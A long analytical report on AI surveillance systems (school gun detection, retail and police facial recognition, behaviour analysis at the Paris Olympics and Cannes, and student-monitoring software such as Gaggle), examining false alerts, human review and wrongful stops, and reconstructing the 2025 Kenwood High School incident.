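Vendors of camera systems have the most complete logs because their analysts see the flags that never reach a customer. A district sees the alerts it receives, and the public usually sees only what a vendor or district chooses to release. In Baltimore County, getting two percentages required a state investigation. According to Blad, no federal agency tracks how schools use AI detection. Yet in March 2026, lawmakers in at least three states were considering bills to require weapon detection at the entrances of all public schools.

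No study has shown that these systems prevent shootings. Undark reports "little to no empirical evidence" that they have done so in a real setting such as a school. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told the magazine that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that researchers don't yet know how well they work in the real world. Prevention is hard to study because most schools go many years without a shooting, with or without a detector. Confiscating a gun doesn't prove that a shooting was prevented, since the owner might never have fired it.

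False alarms and unanswered alerts are much easier to count. None of the published figures includes the number of unanswered alerts, and without it a school can't know how often its choice between fail-open and fail-closed would matter.

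## The record of facial recognition in shops, streets and schools

Live facial recognition alerts concern a person's identity, which often makes them harder to check by eye than alerts about objects such as guns. A closer look can show that a bag of crisps isn't a gun, but it often can't show that a shopper isn't a known thief, because the software flagged the shopper for looking like the thief. A name or an alibi might settle the matter, but staff usually have to stop the person to ask for it. The same shopper can also be wrongly flagged on later visits, because they will still resemble the person on the watchlist.

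Even an identity document may not clear a misidentified person if an officer trusts the match more. In 2023, police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after the Peppermill Casino's system matched him with a man the casino had barred. Killinger had a driver's licence in his own name. According to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, the arresting officer suggested that an employee of the state's motor vehicle department might have been part of a conspiracy. A detective later watched footage of the barred man and saw that he and Killinger were different people. The casino has settled with Killinger, who is also suing the city.

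After a live alert, somebody has to decide quickly whether to approach the person. When police search a database after a crime, a detective uploads a picture of an unknown suspect and the software returns similar faces, sometimes from millions of photographs. The detective usually has time to check the results, but a mistake can do more harm because the arrest may come months later and hundreds of miles away, when an innocent person can no longer easily show where they were at the time of the crime.

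### Rite Aid's watchlist

The FTC (2023) alleged in a court complaint that Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used live facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 without telling its customers. Rite Aid settled, so no trial has tested these allegations.

Rite Aid's watchlist held at least tens of thousands of people, most of whom the company suspected of shoplifting or other crimes in its shops. Employees took pictures from security cameras or with their phones, and some photographed driver's licences or video screens. The company trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely. Many were blurry or badly lit. One picture, which came with an instruction to contact the police, caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day someone uploaded it.

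When the software found a match, employees received both pictures on their phones, along with an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. For a "911 Alert", employees had to call the police immediately and report that a potentially violent person had come in.

Rite Aid's system was fail-closed in principle, because employees were supposed to act only if they believed the match was accurate. But the company never taught them how to compare faces, and the alerts generally left out the confidence score. Employees were also supposed to call out the name on the watchlist before asking anyone to leave, yet most entries had no name. Employees recorded thousands of cases in which they asked someone to leave because of a match to a nameless entry.

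Rite Aid's head office could have spotted many of the mistakes from the alert log alone. One picture produced more than 900 alerts in five days, at more than 130 shops across the country. Employees in the Bronx uploaded another picture in May 2020, and by July it had produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. Rite Aid left such pictures in the database, though it could have suspended any that produced matches on both coasts within a day.

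Nobody knows what share of the alerts were false. Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded thousands of false matches, but they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts, which violated company policy. This is the closest thing to a public count of unanswered alerts, although employees may have dealt with some matches without recording the outcome.

In one case, Rite Aid employees called the police about a Black woman and asked her to leave, although they described the matching picture as "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl over a false match. The burden also fell unevenly, because about 80 per cent of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but only about 40 per cent of its shops with facial recognition were.

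Rite Aid would have risked little by waiting. A shoplifter can't do much damage in the minute it takes to compare two pictures, and an employee can watch the person in the meantime. Rite Aid had an instruction for this, "Observe and Provide Customer Service", but employees who received it more often recorded asking the customer to leave than observing them.

The settlement bans Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security or surveillance. According to the FTC, the company must also delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. Before using another automated biometric system, it must have proof that the system is accurate. It must then tell people when it adds them to the database or acts against them, and the FTC says it must shut the system down if it has reason to believe that inaccuracies are putting customers at risk.

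### Facewatch and British shops

Facewatch supplies live facial recognition to British retailers, including Sainsbury's, B&M and Home Bargains. It sent shops more than 50,000 alerts in April 2026 and claims that its technology is 99.98 per cent accurate, as Carroll (2026) reports in *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech*. That figure could mean that 0.02 per cent of alerts are wrong, which would be about ten false alerts that month, or that 0.02 per cent of shoppers trigger a false alert, which would be 200 for every million shoppers.

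Neither reading covers an innocent person whom a shop has put on the watchlist, because the software has matched the right face. A former security guard alleges that shops have added innocent people for "malicious reasons", according to Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026). Comparing the two pictures more carefully wouldn't protect these people. A reviewer would need to see the evidence of the alleged theft.

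Big Brother Watch says it was in contact in one year with 21 people whom shops had wrongly flagged as criminals. We can't calculate an error rate from that number, because people who leave quietly may never contact a campaign group. The individual accounts are similar. Shipton (2026) reports in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* that in April 2025 an employee at a B&M in Cardiff told Byron Long, 66, in front of other customers that he was barred. Security at a Home Bargains asked Ian Clayton, 67, to leave in February 2026. A Budgens shop did the same to Lavinia McIntyre, a former police officer, according to Big Brother Watch's *Ex-police officer wrongly flagged as a shoplifter in shop using facial recognition* (2026).

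The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into B&M over Long's case in February 2026. In August 2026, Sainsbury's paused facial recognition only at its Dulwich shop after staff wrongly treated a man as a shoplifter, according to Big Brother Watch's *Sainsbury's pause live facial recognition in one shop following an error* (2026). A month earlier, the OECD's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Shopper During Crime Prevention Rollout* (2026) reported that the company was expanding Facewatch to 150 shops.

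### False alerts per face and per alert

London's Metropolitan Police runs the best-documented street system. The system led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. For calendar year 2025, the local news site SE Londoner reports more than 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests. By November 2026, the force credited the technology with more than 3,000 arrests since 2024, according to UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London*.

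The Met puts its false-alert rate at 0.0003 per cent, or about one in 300,000 faces. That figure helps someone decide whether to worry about walking past the cameras, but an officer who has just received an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false, which is much higher. If each of the 962 arrests began with a separate correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, and at most about 1 per cent of them were false. That would be far better than the record of any gun-detection system with public figures, but it could still be about 3,000 times the Met's published rate.

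British Transport Police cameras scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). About 0.0003 per cent of faces again triggered a false alert, but this time 100 per cent of alerts were false. One alert is too few to judge the software, but the result shows why the base rate matters. If nobody on the watchlist walks past, every alert is false, however rare alerts are.

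People who run the same system can also disagree about its error rate. In Killinger's lawsuit, the Peppermill Casino's security director testified that the false-positive rate was around 10 per cent, while a former guard said that up to half of the alerts on his shifts were false. Good records would settle the disagreement if guards identified each person flagged. An alert can't be reliably counted as correct or false if the person leaves before anyone checks.

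Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force says that the sample is very small and that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant. The sample is small, but if half the people scanned had been Black and errors had been equally likely for everyone, the chance of eight or more out of ten would still have been only about 5 per cent. Black people make up much less than half of London's population.

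The Met may have used a different comparison, such as the makeup of its watchlist. A list with many Black faces could produce more false matches with Black passers-by even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. The software itself is another possible cause, since the National Physical Laboratory found that false matches were more common for Black people at low thresholds. Either way, officers would be more likely to approach innocent Black people.

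### Shaun Thompson's stop and court case

In 2024, the Met's software mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for his brother, who was on the watchlist, and officers stopped him in central London, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* describes the stop as prolonged. A second look at the pictures might not have prevented it, because brothers can look alike to people too. A quick identity check should have been able to end it, so how long officers hold someone matters as well as how often they stop the wrong person.

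Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's facial recognition policy in the High Court, which ruled for the police on 21 April 2026. According to Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, the judges had to answer the narrow question of whether the policy, adopted in September 2024, was lawful and had the "quality of law". Page (2026) writes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that, in practice, this meant deciding whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights.

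The ruling therefore doesn't establish that officers treated Thompson properly or that the software is free of racial bias. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports that the court said the risk of discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", so the court had little argument on that point to assess. Starkey's (2026) *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* reported on the day of the judgment that an appeal was planned.

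### Automatic alerts in New Orleans

Project NOLA, a private non-profit, runs more than 200 facial recognition cameras in New Orleans. Until April 2025, its system automatically sent possible matches to police officers' phones, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that officers received the name and current location of the possible match.

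The alerts were fail-open until an officer set off to find someone, because nobody had to confirm the match first. The officer could still compare the face with the picture on arrival, but would already expect to meet a wanted person.

Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts after discovering that some officers had downloaded the app, ALT 92.3 reports. She was not sure the alerts complied with a city ordinance. The ordinance allowed facial recognition only after an incident and with a supervisor's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA's facial recognition push raises legal and civil rights questions*. A rule requiring approval for every search has little effect if officers can get the results directly from a private network.

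Project NOLA's staff now receive the alerts and may then notify the police, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Who Controls Live Facial Recognition*. This puts a person between the software and the officer, but that person works for the organisation that runs the cameras and helps choose who is on the watchlist. The list has roughly 250 people, including some the non-profit considers to be involved in violent crime. There appear to be no public figures on how many alerts were false.

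### Lockport and New York's school ban

The Lockport school district in western New York switched on a $1.4 million facial recognition system in January 2020. State officials had allowed it on conditions that included keeping students out of the database of potential threats, according to Time. The software could still mistake a student for someone in the database. The condition also prevented the system from recognising a current student as a threat, although current students carried out many of the attacks in the Secret Service's study.

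The system ran for less than a year. Parents went to court, and in December 2020 the state suspended the use of such technology in schools, according to the ACLU's *New York Creates First-in-the-Nation Moratorium on Facial Recognition in Schools* (2020). In September 2023, the state's education commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned schools from buying or using facial recognition. Her order lets districts decide whether to use other biometric technology, such as digital fingerprinting, according to American School & University's *New York state bans use of facial recognition technology in schools* (2023).

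Rosa's decision followed a state report that concluded the risks to privacy and civil rights outweighed the possible security benefits. According to WAMC's *New York State bans facial recognition technology in schools* (2023), a state education official also cited false positives and said the ban might be revisited if the technology improved. Better software would address only part of the objection, because even a perfectly accurate system would scan every child's face.

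### Arrests after database searches

The American Civil Liberties Union has listed 14 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed mistaken face matches, according to INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*. Most involve database searches, but the version of the list in ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial* also includes Killinger, whom a casino's live system flagged. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower count of at least nine as of March 2026.

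The count of fourteen is a minimum because police often don't have to disclose that they used facial recognition, so a person may never learn why officers suspected them. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the count without knowing how many searches police run.

Many police departments try to prevent these arrests by telling detectives to treat a match only as a lead. The department in Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy when its detective Ryan Kilmer investigated a cheque fraud. According to a lawsuit described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the policy did not allow detectives to identify a suspect from a match alone. The suit alleges that Kilmer did so anyway, which led to the arrest and jailing of Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank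 when someone presented the cheque.

In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so Osorio still has to prove that Kilmer made no adequate check. If he can, the case will show that a written rule is weak when the detective decides whether he has followed it. A department could instead require a supervisor to see the independent evidence before anyone applies for a warrant.

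That evidence has to be independent of the face match. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, got a warrant for Robert Dillon after a face match and a photo line-up. Dillon lives more than 300 miles away and says he has never been to the town (Biometric Update, *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*). Police point out that two witnesses picked his photograph (Biometric Update, *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*). But the software had selected Dillon because he looked like the man in the surveillance pictures, so witnesses who had seen that man might well choose him too. Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that extra steps like this can make an unreliable match look stronger. Phone location records or a receipt from another city would be a better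 test, because neither depends on what the suspect looks like.

Some police departments use facial recognition without a formal policy. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had none when a match led them to Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who then spent six months in jail on a bank theft charge. She sued the city after the charges were dismissed. The city denies violating her rights and says its investigators also used other methods, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

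British police make similar mistakes. In November 2026, the police inspectorate found that some officers had treated the software's scores as entirely accurate and made no further inquiries, according to Big Brother Watch. The ICO's audit of the Met found more serious problems with database searches than with live cameras. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that all three of the audit's urgent recommendations concerned database searches. The inspectorate found that forces weren't recording how they used these searches, so Britain can't reliably count the wrongful arrests that followed them.

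## The record of behaviour analysis and student monitoring

A reviewer checking a behaviour alert has to judge what somebody meant, which a picture or message may not show. Education Week (2019) described a case in which Social Sentinel, a company whose software scanned social media for threats, flagged a college student who had threatened on Twitter to shoot his professor for scheduling an early morning exam. Police arrested the student, who said he had intended no harm. People can agree about what he wrote and still disagree about whether the alert was a false positive.

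There is no agreed test for "aggression" or "loitering", so developers tend to use something a camera can measure instead, such as raised arms or an unattended bag. The software can detect these correctly and still be wrong about whether there is any danger.

### The trial at the Paris Olympics

The best public evidence on behaviour analysis in video comes from France. A May 2023 law allowed software to analyse live camera feeds at large sporting and cultural events until 31 March 2025. The Paris police, the national railway SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP used a program from Wintics, and the city of Cannes used one from Videtics. The trial was fail-closed because the software only alerted an operator to a scene, who then decided whether to send anyone.

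The Comité d'évaluation's official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), separates two kinds of false positive. In a technical false positive, the software misreads the scene, such as by mistaking a bench for a suitcase. In an operational false positive, it reads the scene correctly but nobody needs the alert, as when an authorised worker walks onto the tracks. Some alerts are hard to classify. If a suitcase's owner is standing just outside the picture, the software is correct that nobody is visible beside the suitcase, but the suitcase hasn't been abandoned.

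The table shows RATP's alerts during the Olympics.

| Event | Alerts | Technical false positives | Relevant to operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into a closed area | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| Crowd density | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |

About 75 per cent of these 2,085 alerts were technically correct, but only 14, or 0.7 per cent, were relevant to operations. The second figure may understate the software's usefulness, because RATP had so many staff in its stations that they may already have been dealing with some of the problems it found. Each operator also set its own criteria. The Paris police said 55 of their 431 detections during the Paralympics, about 13 per cent, were useful.

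The software did best on mostly geometric tasks. It could usually tell whether somebody had crossed a line, although a person standing on a platform could appear to be on the tracks, and branches moving in the wind set off alerts at one site. It also measured crowd density fairly well, partly because operators often set the threshold high, for example at a group of more than ten people with over five per square metre.

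Abandoned objects were much harder to detect accurately. Of SNCF's 270 alerts about them during the Olympics, 168 were technically false, 81 correctly identified cleaning equipment, and SNCF considered only the remaining 21 relevant. The software also mistook people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects. If such an alert had gone straight to a bomb disposal team, the team would have been sent to deal with a person.

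Fall detection performed even worse. During setup, the Paris police's software confused people on the ground with any object of similar size, so the police didn't use the feature during the Games. In Cannes, the software mistook the pavement for a fallen person. Even correctly detecting a person on the ground wouldn't have shown that they had fallen, since people also lie down on purpose.

### Alarms that nobody handled in Cannes

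The Cannes trial provides a rare count of alarms that reviewers didn't get to. During the film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms. The municipal police officers assigned to review them, one on duty at a time, handled 25,639, leaving 11,555 (31 per cent). If the software ran throughout the festival's twelve days, it raised an alarm about every 28 seconds on average.

None of the alarms that the officers handled required anyone to go to the scene. If the others were similar, probably no more than one or two of them did. In a fail-open system, all 11,555 alarms would have gone to officers on the street. The fail-closed design avoided that, but it could also have left a real emergency unseen in the queue.

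Cannes later raised the alert threshold, chose lower cameras and gave reviewers a better screen. Staff found the alerts at the Christmas market more manageable, though many were still wrong. Cannes was the only place in the trial to test gun detection. At the festival, the software had flagged people who were holding out an arm or scratching their nose, and missed some guns that police officers were carrying. By the Christmas market, it could detect soldiers' rifles but still flagged bag straps and pushchairs as weapons. Officers checked only one alert in person during all the Cannes trials, and found a blunt katana that somebody had won at a funfair.

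### What France learned and did next

Few alerts in the trial led to an intervention. The Comité d'évaluation counted one intervention by the Paris police, over an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne, and four by SNCF during the Olympics and Paralympics. RATP staff also responded to a few intrusions and abandoned objects.

Heavy policing makes these numbers hard to interpret. CNCDH's *Les libertés à l'épreuve des grands événements* (2025), an opinion from France's national human rights commission, describes an unprecedented security operation with a very strong police presence. Software adds little where officers are already present or where staff can't respond in time, and SNCF didn't use it in stations of the second kind for that reason.

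Nobody knows how much the software missed. The committee asked operators to stage events such as an abandoned bag and see whether the software detected them, but few ran even limited checks for misses. At the committee's request, police checked one day's results at Vaires-sur-Marne and found that the software had detected both police patrols that entered the area. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

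The operators also disagreed about whether the software should mark the event on the picture. It only named the type of event. RATP would have liked the event marked, while SNCF preferred its staff to analyse the picture without being influenced. The face-matching experiments, in which a label changed how volunteers judged the same photographs, give SNCF's preference some support. On a crowded platform, though, a reviewer who can't find what triggered the alert may cancel it too quickly.

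Members of the French Sénat who reviewed the trial concluded in February 2025 that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it. They saw a case for extending the trial, partly because all the operators had praised the technology. Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, was less impressed, noting that, according to both the committee and members of parliament, the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Games. An Assemblée nationale paper on the bill for the 2030 Winter Games discusses using the software there. Venues with fewer police would be a better test of whether the software helps.

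### Raised arms at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) tried using behaviour analysis to detect aggression at Willesden Green, a London Underground station. It settled for detecting raised arms, which its documents called a "common behaviour linked to acts of aggression", according to Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers*. A reviewer can easily see whether someone's arms are raised, but it is harder to tell whether the person is angry, waving to a friend or trying to warn other passengers. Someone who threatened a passenger while keeping his hands in his pockets would not trigger an alert.

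The system also looked for fare evasion, which included jumping over the barriers, crawling under them and following another passenger through. An article quoted in a rail forum thread, *AI CCTV analysis at Willesden Green*, reports more than 26,000 fare-evasion alerts over eleven months, or nearly 80 a day. In June 2023 there were 3,802, about 127 a day. Some alerts were for children following their parents through the gate. TfL had trained the software to detect this behaviour, but the children weren't necessarily evading a fare, so TfL had to change the settings.

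The possible consequences of an alert also grew during the trial. At first, TfL blurred all faces and kept the data for two weeks. Techdirt reports that after six months TfL decided to unblur the faces of suspected fare evaders. A passenger flagged by mistake, who would previously have stayed anonymous, could then be identified as a suspect.

### How schools monitor what pupils write

Gaggle, GoGuardian and ManagedMethods sell software that monitors pupils' online activity. According to Fortune (2025), Gaggle's program scans what pupils write or search for on school laptops and tablets 24 hours a day, and on their own devices when they are logged into a school account. When it finds signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the problem might be serious.

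Two groups review each Gaggle alert, as with Omnilert alerts in Baltimore County, and the group that knows the pupil reviews it second. A screenshot of a violent paragraph may not show that it comes from a short story for English class, though the pupil's teacher would probably know.

An alert can expose a pupil's private writing even if it leads to no intervention and is never passed to the police. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in one year, about a tenth of the district's enrolment, according to the Education Reporting Collaborative's *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. The flagged documents included poems, college essays and writing about heartbreak and suicide. Reporters found that anyone with a link to the files could read them without a password. The district had also released documents to the reporters without removing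 pupils' names.

### Homework and photographs in Lawrence, Kansas

The Associated Press used a public records request to count alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, as part of a national investigation. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 triggered by homework.

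By the officials' judgement, more than one alert in three was about a real problem. By comparison, less than 1 per cent of weapon alerts in Baltimore County required police notification. A likely reason for the difference is that distressed teenagers are much more common than guns in schools. But a "real" problem doesn't necessarily mean that somebody was in danger, because Lawrence Public Schools says Gaggle looks for problems ranging from depression and cyberbullying to credible threats of violence.

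The "non-issue" category is also uncertain. The school board's president said some non-urgent alerts were "just students writing a college essay" about their struggles, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has inundated district*. Most of those students were probably fine. But a student in trouble might well choose to write about it, and staff who have read dozens of such essays could dismiss one from a student who needs help.

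Dismissed alerts outnumbered useful ones, but Gaggle was rarely wrong about any one document. The superintendent said it had reviewed more than 11 million items, according to a student editorial, Best of SNO's *Fighting for our rights*. If it scanned at least that many in the ten months AP examined, fewer than one item in 10,000 led to an alert that officials dismissed.

Flagged photographs had more serious consequences for students. In 2024, according to the students' lawsuit, administrators at Lawrence High School summoned several art, journalism and photography students and accused them of uploading indecent images or child pornography. One of them, Opal Morris, said security guards took her out of class for questioning, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. A photography student told The Budget, the school's newspaper, that everyone who took portraits had been flagged, and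 that he knew someone who photographed only landscapes and was still called in.

News From The States reports that none of the students said their work contained nudity, but they struggled to discuss the pictures with administrators because the files had disappeared from their accounts. Even the students who had taken the photographs couldn't look at them. Removing the files was also an intervention, and it happened before anyone had heard from the students and made the next stage of verification harder. The school could have locked the files instead, which would have stopped them spreading while still letting students and administrators look at them together.

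The student editorial raises a similar concern about email. Gaggle blocks flagged messages, so it could delay a pupil's request for an adult's help.

Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025. The judge dismissed the claims against an assistant principal who had allegedly questioned students about the photographs, because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the questioning was clearly unlawful, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kansas School District Officials Shed AI Free Speech Suit*. The free speech and unlawful search claims against the district continue. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that the district had replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods without announcing it, but the judge held that the switch didn't end the case. She later ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees after it took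 months to answer the students' records requests. A jury trial is scheduled for January 2027, according to Schneider's *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (2026).

### Gaggle's claim to save lives

The main argument for these systems is suicide prevention. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) claims that the company helped save 1,088 lives in the 2024–25 school year. It also made 26,855 emergency phone calls and sent 455,348 alerts about questionable content. By its own count, Gaggle helped save about one life for every 25 emergency calls, or one for every 443 calls and alerts combined.

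If the claim about lives saved is roughly right, many parents would accept a lot of false alarms over homework in return. One mother in Vancouver said she would be upset if her daughter's private information leaked, but would also like to avoid a school shooting or a suicide. But nobody can observe what a pupil would have done without the alert. Some would have told a friend, and others would have survived without help. To estimate lives saved, researchers would need to compare suicides and serious self-harm in similar districts with and without the software.

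Lawrence had no such evidence. Asked in a public records request how well Gaggle worked, the district had only a tally of alerts as a record of effectiveness, according to MuckRock's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*. Gaggle told the district it couldn't answer fully because that might reveal intellectual property, and pointed instead to public material such as a survey of educators involved in monitoring. Like Evolv's customers, these educators would rarely notice what the software misses.

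Lawrence's argument, that Gaggle gave staff far fewer alerts to read than the district's older keyword filter, is more modest and easier to believe. The filter produced 546,572 detections after Gaggle launched, and the district said most were false because the filter couldn't judge context. That makes Gaggle better than the filter, but a district could also drop the filter and spend what Gaggle costs on staff. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as employing one extra counsellor.

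### Counsellor, parent, administrator or police

Schools can respond to most of these alerts much more gently than to a report of a gun. A counsellor can ask a pupil how things are going without accusing them of anything. If the alert is false, the pupil loses a few minutes and some privacy. In Lawrence, the district's default was to alert administrators, who also handle discipline, which may help explain why a photography assignment led to questioning.

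Parents can watch a child overnight and often know what a message means, but they are the wrong people to call first if the child has written about abuse at home.

An alert can do the most harm when it goes to the police. AP's investigation also covered a 13-year-old in Tennessee whom police arrested over a message that monitoring software had flagged. The state's approach to threats probably matters as much as the software. ProPublica's *Crackdown on Student Threats* (2024) describes pupils in Tennessee who faced felony charges, sometimes because of rumours and misunderstandings. One was a 13-year-old with autism who told a teacher not to look in his backpack because the school would blow up. The teacher heard him say it, but software that searches every message for threats can give the police many more remarks like it without the tone of voice.

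The Lawrence figures show why an alert's precision depends on the response. If one alert in three is real and no reviewer is available, the rule for acting first is met only if holding a real alert would do more than twice as much harm as acting on a false one. A conversation with a counsellor could easily meet that standard. For an arrest, the relevant probability is that the pupil is planning violence, rather than that they have some problem, and it is far lower than one in three.

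Gaggle scans through the night, when schools have no staff on duty. If a pupil searches at midnight for ways to die and nobody at the school answers the alert, the pupil could die if it is held until morning. This is one of the easiest cases for defending a fail-open default, as long as the intervention is a call to a parent or an on-call counsellor rather than a visit from armed officers.

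## Three school incidents reconstructed: Kenwood, Oviedo and Nashville

Three incidents at American schools in 2025 left enough records and statements to reconstruct them step by step. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, police pointed guns at students over an alert that reviewers had already cancelled. In Oviedo, Florida, a vendor's analysts forwarded a picture of a boy with a clarinet, and his school locked down. At Antioch High School in Nashville, a student opened fire in the cafeteria, and the gun-detection software raised no alert.

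These three incidents show how failures can happen but not how often, so a school can't use them to judge which failure it is most likely to have. One case is enough to prove that a cancelled alert can still bring armed police. But reporters had no reason to cover the many Baltimore County alerts that staff cancelled without further trouble, and nobody can report on a hidden gun that a pupil carried home unnoticed.

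### Kenwood, minute by minute

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, and three friends were waiting outside the school after football practice. They had been there since about 6:30 p.m., eating Doritos their coach had given them. The times in the table come from Baltimore County Public Schools, except for the dispatch time, which comes from the students' later legal complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

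| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert about Allen |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three reviewers examine the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal contacts the school resource officer |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The reviewers were the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police sergeant who works with the schools. According to the complaint, they recognised the object as a bag of crisps. The sergeant had helped to cancel the alert 17 minutes before other officers from his department arrived to act on it.

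The principal's message would have come very late if Allen had been an attacker. Officers arrived 19 minutes after the alert, whereas 34 of the 41 school attacks in the Secret Service's study ended within five minutes. A late response can still help, because a pupil can carry a gun for hours without firing it. But by 7:17 there was little to gain from skipping one more check, and its result had been available for 11 minutes.

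### How the principal missed the cancellation

The principal, Kate Smith, received the alert as a text message with a link to the video. She opened the link, paused the video and enlarged the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that zooming in on a phone screen "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message", The Baltimore Banner reported. Smith told investigators she noticed the cancellation only after the police told her the school grounds were clear.

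By then she had also tried to contact safety staff. The Banner's account doesn't make clear whether she did so before or after contacting the school resource officer. If she tried safety staff first and nobody answered, she treated the lack of an answer as a reason to go ahead, as a fail-open system does. If she tried them only afterwards, she acted on the picture alone.

According to IBTimes UK's description of the complaint, Smith took a screenshot of Allen with the bag and sent it to the school resource officer, John Douglas, who forwarded it to the police. Screenshots are a problem for any system that relies on cancellations. Omnilert can notify everyone who received the original alert, but not someone who got a copy from a colleague.

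The warning also seems to have lost Smith's doubt before it reached the officers. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, Smith asked for the police but wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. Six minutes later, the first officer arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The quotation has passed through two news outlets, so her exact wording may differ.

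The students' lawsuit alleges that the officers did have the picture that started the alarm and failed to review it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News. Simpson (2026) writes in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* that the officers had not seen the cancellation.

Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something goes very wrong, "you have multiple failure points". At Kenwood, Omnilert's analyst, the principal, the school resource officer and the responding officers could each have stopped the alert. The reviewers whose job was to stop it quickly did so.

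### Who received the alert

Five of the fifteen recipients worked for the school system and ten for the police department. According to the complaint, an automated cancellation went to the same people, and Omnilert agrees that they all received it. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, asks why none of the ten police recipients told the officers on their way to the school. The reason may be that a text message on ten phones doesn't necessarily reach the dispatch desk, and the people who read it had nothing left to do once the alert was cancelled.

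Shortly after the incident, Myriam Rogers, then the district's superintendent, said that emergency personnel have the information at the third step of the process, once somebody has verified a credible threat (quoted in CBS News, *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). But if the complaint is right, ten police employees received the Kenwood alert before the district's reviewers had made any decision.

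The inspector general also found that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. This is a good reason not to send the police unverified alerts. Early copies "for awareness" save some time if the alert is real, but they also create ten more places where someone could act on an alert the reviewers have rejected.

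The district could have chosen an even faster setup. When the district bought the system, Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) reported that the platform could lock doors and notify the police automatically. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, argued that this automated response determines whether people live or die.

At Kenwood, the first officer arrived two minutes after the dispatch, and the review took up to two minutes. If the software had automatically called the police at 7:04, officers could have reached Allen about when the reviewers cancelled the alert. Sending officers at once and recalling them if the alert proved false would have been very risky at this school.

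### What training the district could document

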